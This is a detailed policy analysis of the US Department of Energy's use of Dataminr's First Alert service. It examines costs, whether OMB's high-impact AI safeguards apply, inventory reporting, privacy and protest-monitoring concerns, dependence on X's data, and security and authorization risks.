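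Forrester's composite organization pays about $6,700 per user in the first year. At that rate, ten accounts at DOE headquarters would cost about $67,000 a year, and 200 accounts across the department would cost about $1.3 million. DOE's actual rate could be quite different, because the price may depend on extra features and data connections, and a large customer may get a discount. A single feed into a shared display might not be priced per user.

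No known DOE contract with Dataminr shows whether the system replaces staff or what it saves. Such a contract may be hard to find because agencies often buy software through intermediaries. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, describes itself as Dataminr's "Master Government Aggregator" and sells First Alert with the help of other resellers. DOE's payment could be listed under a reseller's name or be part of a larger software order. A company that runs a DOE site could also have bought the service itself, and that purchase might not appear as a separate federal contract.

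## Which federal safeguards apply to this use?

The main federal safeguards for AI are mandatory only for tools an agency classifies as "high-impact". DOE probably did not classify its Dataminr tool that way, which would make testing and monitoring the alerts largely optional. The current rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the OMB memo known as M-25-21, which took effect on April 3, 2025.

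### The "principal basis" test

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with binding, legal or otherwise substantial effects on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to programs such as education, housing, credit and employment
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
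- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Decisions during an emergency at a nuclear weapons plant could easily affect the last three. It is harder to decide whether an alert is "a principal basis" for those decisions, because OMB does not define the phrase. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, while "principal" suggests that a minor contribution isn't enough. OMB adds that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't avoid the label by having an employee approve each decision.

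OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers safety-critical functions of government facilities and emergency services, and another the security of government facilities. DOE's tool could plausibly fall under either. A third covers the transport, safety and use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents, but none mentions nuclear or radioactive materials. This probably matters little, because the list is not exhaustive and the general definition covers health and safety.

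The presumption applies to a listed use only if the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, so an office that thinks its tool only informs people could conclude that the presumption does not apply. If it does apply, an "appropriate agency official" can rebut it by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the tool does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that judgment at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

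Agencies must also publish a summary of each such determination, where law and policy allow. But in its 2025 reporting guidance, OMB set a procedure and deadline only for publishing waivers, which are exemptions for tools an agency has already classified as high-impact.

### What the label would require

M-25-21 sets seven minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. The last column below is an inference about how DOE could apply them to an alerting service.

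| Safeguard | What OMB requires | What DOE could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and a plan to reduce risks | Run past incidents through the service and time the alerts |
| Impact assessment | A written analysis of benefits, data quality, costs and possible harms, with an independent review and the signature of the official who accepts the risk | Compare the alerts with phone reports and FireGuard warnings |
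| Ongoing monitoring | Continued testing and periodic human review, where feasible | Log false, late and missing alerts |
| Training | Periodic training specific to the tool | Teach officers to check an alert's source and location |
| Human oversight | Oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Keep calling sites during a storm even if no alert arrives |
| Review and appeal | A timely human review for people whom AI-enabled decisions affect, when appropriate | Probably little, unless an alert led to action against a person |
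| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Let site staff report errors |

DOE would not need Dataminr's source code for the testing. OMB tells agencies that lack access to a vendor's models to query the service and observe the results, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the output.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these safeguards, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer has certified. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding, in a written risk assessment, that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. An emergency office could plausibly argue that a requirement would impede its operations, since turning off a source of warnings until someone finishes an assessment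 might leave staff worse informed. The chief AI officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

### The rules in force when DOE deployed the tool

In January 2025, agencies were still following M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That memo had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. M-25-21 merged the two categories, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Both memos use the "principal basis" test.

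M-24-10 set an earlier deadline for the minimum safeguards, December 1, 2024, which was a month before DOE deployed the tool. If DOE had considered the tool safety-impacting, it would have needed to complete an impact assessment, a real-world test and an independent evaluation before using it, unless it had an extension or a waiver. M-25-21 replaced those rules about three months after deployment and gave agencies another year.

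Some of the earlier requirements were also stricter. Only the chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, which required a documented risk assessment and notice to OMB within 30 days. Agencies had to repeat real-world testing at least once a year. Training had to address automation bias, a useful requirement for a service whose users may come to trust it too much. M-25-21 still requires training but does not mention automation bias.

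### Does the Dataminr tool meet the test?

If First Alert reported a tanker leaking chlorine on a highway beside a DOE site, and the site told its workers to shelter before anyone had confirmed the leak, the alert would be the main reason for a decision about people's safety. Acting first could be sensible, because waiting might expose workers to the gas. Network Rail made a similar choice when it stopped trains over a photograph that was probably AI-generated. But if the alert put the tanker on the wrong road, managers might send workers toward the leak.

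In more ordinary use, an officer at headquarters would receive an alert, call the site and act on what the staff there reported. Any decision to evacuate or declare an emergency would depend on the site's own alarms, measurements and witnesses. The alert would only prompt the call, and a call by itself has no significant effect on anyone's safety. DOE's description of the tool, which mentions incident information and faster reporting, fits this use better.

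The case against high-impact status therefore depends on what officers do before acting on an alert. Having an officer review the alert isn't enough, because the officer might simply pass it on. If DOE's procedures require confirmation from a site or a local authority before anyone takes protective action, DOE can reasonably say that the alert is not a principal basis. If officers may act on an unconfirmed alert when time is short, the tool probably is high-impact, at least for those decisions. DOE has not disclosed its procedures. The case for high-impact status would also be stronger if the alerts went to a site's own emergency center rather than to a few accounts at headquarters, since people at the site decide how to protect workers.

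This test is hard to apply to missed events because the definition concerns the AI's output, and when the software discards the only post about a fire, there is no output to act on. Elsewhere in M-25-21, OMB counts a system that "silently declines to take an action" as a possible source of risk, even if the AI "merely informs" a decision. OMB thus recognizes the risks of a tool like DOE's but requires the seven safeguards only for tools that meet the principal-basis test. For other purchased AI, it encourages agencies to keep testing performance in real-world conditions where practicable.

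### Why the entry has no risk information

OMB's form may explain the lack of risk information that FedScoop noticed. Agencies must answer the form's nine questions about risk management only for uses that are fully deployed and that the agency has determined to be high-impact. They can leave all nine blank for any other use.

The form has a separate question on whether the use is high-impact. FedScoop does not report DOE's answer, but the available evidence suggests that it was no. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, published by AI Analytics, lists the 115 high-impact systems for which agencies filled in the vendor field. Nine belong to DOE, and none names Dataminr. Two are Microsoft Copilot products and one is an OpenAI system, all at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The other six have vendor entries such as "Not available", "Open source development" and "Python".

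The nine entries also suggest that DOE followed OMB's rule about the risk questions. For the two Copilot products, the only ones it had deployed, DOE answered "Not Applicable" to the question about appeals. It left that question blank for the other seven, which were pilots or still in development. If DOE had classified the Dataminr tool as high-impact, FedScoop should have found similar answers in the tool's entry.

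This evidence is not conclusive. DOE has 29 high-impact uses, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, so it left the vendor field blank for 20 of them. The Dataminr tool could be among those 20 if DOE named the company elsewhere in the entry, such as in the tool's title. FedScoop does not say which field it found the name in.

DOE could also have chosen "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact" on the form, as agencies did for 110 systems. That would be more informative than a plain no, because it would mean that someone at DOE had recognized the tool as one of OMB's listed uses and should have recorded a reason for rejecting the label.

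Even if DOE answered no, it may still have tested the alerts, trained its officers or written rules for confirming reports, but the form would not have required it to report any of this. AI Analytics records blank answers as "not stated" for this reason. DOE also posted its inventory more than two months before the April 2026 deadline, when agencies could still be working on safeguards for tools they had classified as high-impact.

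### How DOE reviews its own AI

According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (October 2025), a High-Impact AI Working Group with members from across the department developed a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. DOE planned to share the checklist with all its offices to use when planning AI projects. The plan does not include the checklist's questions.

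DOE's offices also report high-impact uses during the annual inventory. The department then works with the office that owns the tool to decide whether the use is high-impact and confirm the safeguards are in place. If the office can't meet a requirement, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver or whether DOE may have to stop using the tool.

Self-reporting is a weak point in this process. The office that wants to keep using a tool is usually the first to judge whether the tool needs extra work, and it has a reason to say no. M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer for the impact assessment, but only high-impact tools need that assessment. An office that mistakenly reports its tool as ordinary could therefore avoid the review most likely to catch the mistake.

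Two DOE checks could help. Staff from the chief information officer's office and the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies verify the inventory before it goes to OMB. The chief information officer also reviews planned technology purchases and, according to the October 2025 plan, will ask for a completed checklist when a purchase involves AI. By then DOE had been using Dataminr for nine months, so the original purchase probably did not go through that step, though a renewal might.

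The AI Governance Board oversees the working group, with the deputy secretary as chair and the chief AI officer as vice chair. All members must be federal employees, although the board can hear from the contractors that run DOE's laboratories and plants. The board sets policy and settles disputes that its subgroups can't resolve. DOE requires it to meet at least once a year, while M-24-10 had required it to meet at least twice. With 340 AI uses to oversee, the board is unlikely to examine an alerting subscription unless someone brings it a specific problem.

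After the plan came out, DOE approved another policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI that creates text, images and other content. The policy probably doesn't cover software that only sorts posts by topic and location, but it is likely to apply if DOE officials use Dataminr's live briefs, because those are generated text.

### Similar tools at other agencies

Customs and Border Protection, the agency that polices US borders, classified a comparable kind of tool as high-impact. Its entry, "Open Source and Social Media Analysis", names the product NexisXplore. The agency gave the same label to a tool from Babel Street, which also sells software for searching public online information. AI Analytics lists both as deployed for law enforcement, with an appeal process in place.

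Like Dataminr, these tools use public posts, but for a different purpose. OMB's presumed list names social media monitoring "in law enforcement contexts", where an agency may use a post to decide whether to question or investigate someone. DOE says it uses Dataminr to learn of incidents. An appeal process makes sense for a traveler whom an officer stops because of a post, but an alert about a grass fire gives nobody a decision to appeal. DOE's use would be closer to law enforcement monitoring if its undisclosed alert topics included protesters or people who had made threats.

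Two other entries are closer to DOE's use because they concern events. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives classified ShotSpotter as high-impact. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect possible gunfire and alert police, who then go to check the scene. NASA's only high-impact entry is camera software that its protective services office uses for security and operations. These cases make it harder to argue that a warning system can't be high-impact because people respond to it, but they don't show that DOE made a mistake. OMB's list includes law enforcement's detection of weapons or violent activity, which covers ShotSpotter, and police may act on its alerts more directly than DOE officers act on Dataminr's.

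Agencies differ enormously in how often they use the label. The percentages here follow from the counts in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Department of Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Department of Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
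| Department of Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

Some of this variation is reasonable, since a hospital system makes more decisions about individuals than a space agency does. But it is hard to believe that the health department has only two uses that could significantly affect someone's health, rights or benefits. In 2024 the department had four uses in the categories that required extra risk management, and FedScoop found that none of the four had the high-impact label in 2025.

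DOE also appears to apply the high-impact label unevenly. Oak Ridge gave it to Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, while DOE apparently did not give it to Dataminr, which warns of emergencies near nuclear weapons sites. The laboratory may have been cautious and read the definition more broadly than the office that reported the Dataminr tool. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) describes the label as "applied inconsistently across agencies", and these entries support that criticism.

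Reviewers also found gaps in the earlier inventories. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined the 2024 lists, in which agencies identified 227 of 1,757 systems as likely to affect civil rights or physical safety. Commercial vendors had built more than half of the 227 entirely on their own, and agencies did not report who built 60 of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* calls for better inventories.

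In the 2025 lists, agencies left each safeguard question blank for about 71 percent of high-impact systems. This overstates the problem, because OMB did not require answers for pilots and systems still in development. But the blanks mean the public usually can't tell from the inventory whether an agency has tested a high-impact system, let alone one without that label.

### What outside experts recommended

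Dia Adams, board chair of the Washington think tank The AI Table, told FedScoop that using AI to replace human expertise in emergency services risks "unclear decision-making, data bias and weakened oversight". Adams recommended keeping people involved, requiring audit trails and testing models under rare conditions.

DOE is not known to have removed anyone from its emergency centers, so the warning about replacing expertise goes further than the evidence on this tool. Officers probably already review the alerts, because someone has to call the site. Adams's other two recommendations would be more useful. An audit trail could record when each alert arrived, who checked it, what site staff said and what officials did next. DOE could use the same records to measure how early and how accurate the alerts are, and to check whether officers ever act before confirming one. This would add only modest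 work, because the emergency centers already have to document their notifications during an incident.

Stress tests are harder to run because DOE has few serious emergencies to test against, and an exercise like the one at Pantex produces no public posts unless someone writes them. DOE could give Dataminr invented posts about a fire at a remote site, mixed with jokes, copies and old photographs, and see which produced an alert. It could also replay archived posts from the Windy Deuce fire. Neither test would reproduce a real accident exactly, but both could reveal obvious failures, such as reporting that a fire outside the fence is at a building inside it.

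Georgetown professor Stephen Weymouth warned that the government could become too reliant on an automated system before anyone has established that it works. His warning applies equally to tools that only inform people and tools that make decisions, and it is a good reason for DOE to run such tests even if OMB does not require them.

Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, said agencies should "be very careful if you're deferring decisions to these AI models", because deferring more and more decisions would give AI companies an unjust amount of power. On the available evidence, DOE has not deferred any decision about evacuating workers or declaring an emergency. It has let Dataminr's software determine which public reports its officers see first. This is a smaller power, and DOE can limit it by keeping its other sources of information and choosing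 its own alert settings.

Hausenloy's warning would become more relevant if DOE moved to First Alert Advanced. An officer who receives a report of smoke still has to work out what it means, but one who receives a forecast of the fire's spread and its likely effect on the site may be tempted to rely on the forecast instead of their own judgment. OMB defines a "significant modification" as an update that meaningfully alters an AI application's impact and makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. An upgrade from alerts to predictions could well qualify. DOE's chief AI officer can reconsider a tool's status at any time, so an upgrade would be a good time to complete the checklist again.

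## What are the privacy and security risks of relying on Dataminr?

People who post publicly near a DOE site, such as neighbors, passing drivers and off-duty employees, can become the source of an alert without knowing it. First Alert usually describes its sources only in general terms, but some messages can be traced to a person. The Intercept found that alerts to the Los Angeles Police Department cited individual posts on X, and that a Dataminr employee sent officers a link to a university professor's post.

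In the fictional hillside fire, an officer who opened the road post would learn that its author was on Mill Road at 2:05 p.m. The author's profile might also show their name, face and employer. All of this is public, and looking at it briefly to find a fire does little harm. The risk grows if DOE stores the posts and can later search them by person.

### What privacy law covers

The Privacy Act of 1974 mainly regulates a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. The agency must announce each system publicly, and people can generally ask to see and correct their own records. These rules probably apply if DOE staff look up alerts by username, but most of them probably don't if DOE files its alerts by date and site, even if some alerts contain names. The Act probably doesn't cover Dataminr's own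 database, because it applies to a contractor only when the contractor runs a system of records on an agency's behalf.

The Act also bars agencies from keeping records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, such as by attending a protest. It allows exceptions if a statute or the person authorizes the record, or if the record is pertinent to authorized law enforcement activity. Federal appeals courts have applied this ban even to records outside a system of records, so it could cover a single saved alert about a named protester. A site's security force could invoke the law enforcement exception more easily than an emergency operations office.

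A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis of what identifiable information a system handles, why the agency needs it and who will see it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to complete one before buying technology that collects, maintains or disseminates such information about the public, and to publish it where practicable. OMB's 2003 guidance requires an assessment when an agency systematically adds personal data from commercial or public sources to its own systems, but not when it queries such a source occasionally. A DOE officer reading alerts in Dataminr's app might not trigger the requirement, but a feed that stores posts in an emergency center's own database probably would.

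It is unclear whether DOE has published an assessment for this tool. FedScoop doesn't mention one in its account of the inventory entry, and DOE could have covered the tool in an assessment of a larger computer system.

### Alerts about protests

Dataminr sent police departments alerts about the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, as The Intercept (2020) reported that July. Gizmodo quotes one post the company relayed to Minneapolis police: "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale."

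The 2025 report on Los Angeles is more detailed because it draws on the police department's own emails. Between October 2023 and April 2024, Dataminr alerted the department to more than 50 protests, at least a dozen of them in advance. Many of the protests concerned the war in Gaza, and some were as far away as Philadelphia and Boston. It is unclear whether the police acted on any of the alerts.

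Some of the messages were also wrong or irrelevant. Journalist Talia Jane said that Dataminr blamed protesters for closing a road in Manhattan that the police had closed. The Los Angeles police received a feed called "L.A. Threats and Disruptions" that included posts by Taylor Swift fans angry at Ticketmaster. An angry joke about a nuclear plant could end up in a similar feed.

The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (2026) reports that immigration agents use social media monitoring and facial recognition to track protesters. This helps explain why critics worry about protest alerts reaching federal agencies, though it isn't evidence about DOE or Dataminr.

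Dataminr argues that it reports news and that police see nothing an ordinary social media user couldn't find. Jason Wilcox, a Dataminr executive, told staff in June 2020 that the service provided "situational awareness", according to Gizmodo. He said the company did not track or profile individual users and restricted the keywords police could request. Twitter took Dataminr's side that year, saying it prohibited surveillance but saw a benefit to society in news alerts and support for first responders, according to an AFP story on NDTV.

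Critics answer that no officer could find these posts unaided. Dataminr claims in its marketing that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1 percent of its data. Jennifer Granick, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that police were spending taxpayers' money to monitor protected political activity. Civil liberties advocates also argue that people may censor themselves if they expect the police to read their posts.

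The critics have the stronger case on planned protests. An emergency office may need to know about a march that blocks a road, whoever is marching, but not about a rally announced for next week. Dataminr drew this distinction itself in December 2020, when it told the D.C. police that its agreements ruled out alerts about planned protests. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles police were receiving such alerts, so either the rules had changed or Dataminr was not applying them consistently. Poulson reports in *Fort Meade's new contract monitoring Twitter* that the company blocks searches for the keyword "protest". If so, the block did not keep protests out of the alerts, one of which reported a "Protest mentioning Israel".

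No known public source shows DOE using the tool to monitor protests. Its sites do attract protests, however, and a few protesters have broken in. In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. A site has a legitimate interest in a crowd outside its fence, but following announced rallies would do little to prevent a break-in, because people planning one have good reason not to post about it. DOE could ease much of the concern by publishing a list of topics it has excluded from its alerts, which would reveal little about its security.

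### Access to X and other platforms

Dataminr depends on data that other companies own, and its access to X has long been a main selling point. It buys X's full stream of public posts, known as the "firehose". X's *Enterprise data customers* lists Dataminr, and X's partner page for the company advertises First Alert to public agencies, so Dataminr appears to still have this access. North Dakota's Department of Emergency Services cited the relationship as a reason to buy First Alert without competition, calling Dataminr the only official Twitter data partner with an event detection product designed for the public sector.

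Twitter has restricted access to its data before. Fortune (2016) reported that Twitter stopped US intelligence agencies from receiving Dataminr's service, although Dataminr had alerted them to the Brussels attacks 10 minutes before the media did. Fortune (2017) linked Dataminr's decision to drop the Russian state broadcaster RT as a customer to a wider Twitter crackdown on government surveillance. Twitter also cut off SnapTrends, another company that sold social media monitoring to police, according to The Daily Dot. Northeastern Global News reported that disaster relief groups were alarmed when Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would charge for data that had been free.

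Dataminr's contract with X is private and may contain special terms. X's *Developer Agreement* (2025) sets the standard ones.

| X's standard term | Possible effect on DOE's alerts |
|---|---|
| Data customers must tell X about each government user and each new use, and X may refuse | X could block DOE without ending Dataminr's access |
| No surveillance, intelligence gathering or monitoring of protests without X's written approval | Dataminr would need approval to follow a rally at a site's gate |
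| No data for government users whose primary function includes surveillance or intelligence | X could exclude DOE's intelligence office, but probably not an emergency office |
| X may suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes a customer broke the rules | Coverage could shrink during an emergency |
| X may end the agreement for any reason, normally when the subscription period ends | Dataminr might have little time to find other sources |

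X's *Restricted Use Cases* prohibits "alerting" on protests and rallies. Meltwater, which also supplies X's data, tells its customers that a local police force would probably not get permission to monitor social justice protests. The alerts to the Los Angeles police seem to conflict with these rules, and neither X nor Dataminr responded when The Intercept asked about this. If X began enforcing the ban strictly, Dataminr could lose data because of what its police customers do, and DOE would lose coverage too.

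The loss would matter most where few people post. In the earlier ranchland example, with an average of one post per fire, 37 percent of fires produced no post. If half of all posts came from X and Dataminr lost them, the average would fall to 0.5, and the share of fires with no post, which the software must miss, would rise to e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. A city fire that attracts 20 posts on average would still attract 10, enough for an alert in almost every case.

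The one-half figure is hypothetical because X's actual share of Dataminr's useful reports is unknown. Local news, scanner audio and sensors would remain as sources. Coverage would decline in the same way if people near a site stopped using X, and DOE might not notice.

### What DOE's settings could reveal

The locations of the major weapons sites are public, so an adversary would learn nothing from an alert area around Pantex. But if DOE created an alert area along an empty stretch of highway on Monday and deleted it on Wednesday, that could suggest a shipment of nuclear material. A new alert topic about drones near one plant could suggest a weakness there. Both examples are hypothetical.

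Other customers' concerns have become public in ordinary ways. The emails that Los Angeles police released after a public records request included feed titles such as "LA unrest" and "Domestic Demonstrations Awareness". The D.C. Metropolitan Police lieutenant who complained about a misplaced alert in December 2020 also asked Dataminr for "additional filters or triggers" on the planned January 6 protest. From that request, Dataminr could tell exactly what was worrying the police. X's standard terms would also require Dataminr to tell X that DOE was a customer and describe each new use, so X could learn something about the department's interests.

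DOE can reduce this exposure by using large, permanent alert areas and keeping shipments out of the tool. Larger areas would bring in more irrelevant alerts, but officers can filter them out on DOE's own systems, where Dataminr can't see which alerts they keep.

An outage is a more ordinary risk. First Alert runs on Amazon's cloud, according to Dataminr's listing on Amazon's software marketplace, so a failure at Amazon, at Dataminr or in DOE's own network could stop the alerts. Officers could easily miss the failure because a broken feed and a quiet day both produce no alerts. An hourly test message would let them check whether the feed was working.

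An adversary could also post a false report of a fire at one gate to see how quickly guards respond or to draw them away from another gate. A flood of false posts could hide a real one. Officers who call the site before acting would avoid most of the harm, but they would still lose time.

### Cloud authorization

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security review for cloud services that federal agencies buy. Agencies can reuse one another's security assessments, but each still decides for itself whether to authorize a service. The program's marketplace lists each service's stage of review, the number of agencies that have authorized it, and a class from A to D that reflects its documentation and reporting duties. In November 2026, FedRAMP counted 559 certified services.

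Dataminr's *ThreatConnect Achieves FedRAMP Authorization* (2025) reports the authorization of a threat intelligence platform made by ThreatConnect, a cybersecurity company that Dataminr agreed to buy later that year. By May 2026, the FedRAMP marketplace listed ThreatConnect For Government with one agency authorization. That approval doesn't extend to First Alert. Amazon's approval as a host doesn't either, because software that runs on an approved cloud needs its own review. First Alert's current FedRAMP status therefore remains unconfirmed.

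DOE takes this requirement seriously enough to let it delay other projects. In its October 2025 compliance plan, DOE wrote that staff could not use advanced AI tools from leading cloud companies because many critical services were still awaiting FedRAMP authorization. If First Alert had no authorization when DOE deployed it in January 2025, DOE should be able to explain why it accepted the risk. Some of the risks described above would remain even with authorization, since a secure service can still lose its access to X, and its staff may still see what a customer is watching.

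### Reducing the dependence

Georgetown professor Stephen Weymouth told FedScoop that relying on vendors can lead to unforeseen security and privacy vulnerabilities that raise public safety concerns. His warning was general, and he did not identify a flaw in Dataminr.

Building the system inside DOE would solve part of the problem by keeping the alert settings in the department, but DOE would need its own agreements with X and other platforms and could lose access just as Dataminr could. It would also have to match software that Dataminr has developed over many years. North Dakota refused to consider products based on Boolean logic, which combines keywords with "and", "or" and "not", because they had produced poor results. For ordinary incidents near well-known sites, buying the service is more practical, provided DOE keeps sensitive locations out of it and can work without it.

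A second source helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as Dataminr. Factal, a rival alerting company, is also in X's customer directory, so subscribing to both services might not protect DOE if X withdrew its data. Sources that don't depend on social media include FireGuard's satellite data, calls from county dispatchers, and NNSA's portal for live sensor readings, the Radiological Response Data Portal. But DOE has to maintain its alternatives if it expects to rely on them. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing nuclear emergency response*, the portal was more than 15 years old and faced significant challenges when the fund agreed to help upgrade it.

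The audit trail that Dia Adams recommended would also let DOE compare Dataminr with a replacement, but it could preserve people's posts long after they deleted them. DOE could leave out usernames unless investigators needed them. It should also decide in advance what to do with posts from X. X's developer rules require a data customer to delete all X data within 10 business days of losing access, but federal records law may require DOE to keep material that informed an emergency decision.

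DOE could test its fallback procedures by switching off the feed during an exercise, without telling the officers on duty, to see whether they notice and how quickly they can get the same information by phone. A planned change of vendor needs similar preparation, as the FBI's switch from Dataminr to ZeroFox in January 2021 showed.

Contract terms could address the remaining risks. DOE said in its October 2025 plan that it would update its purchasing guidance to protect government data, as OMB's memorandum M-25-22 requires. Under the memorandum, agencies must prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic agency data without consent. It also covers contract renewals since the fall of 2025, so DOE could add this protection even though it bought the service earlier. The contract should also limit which Dataminr employees can see DOE's alert areas, require the company to promptly report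 a breach or the loss of a major data source, and require it to delete DOE's settings when the contract ends.
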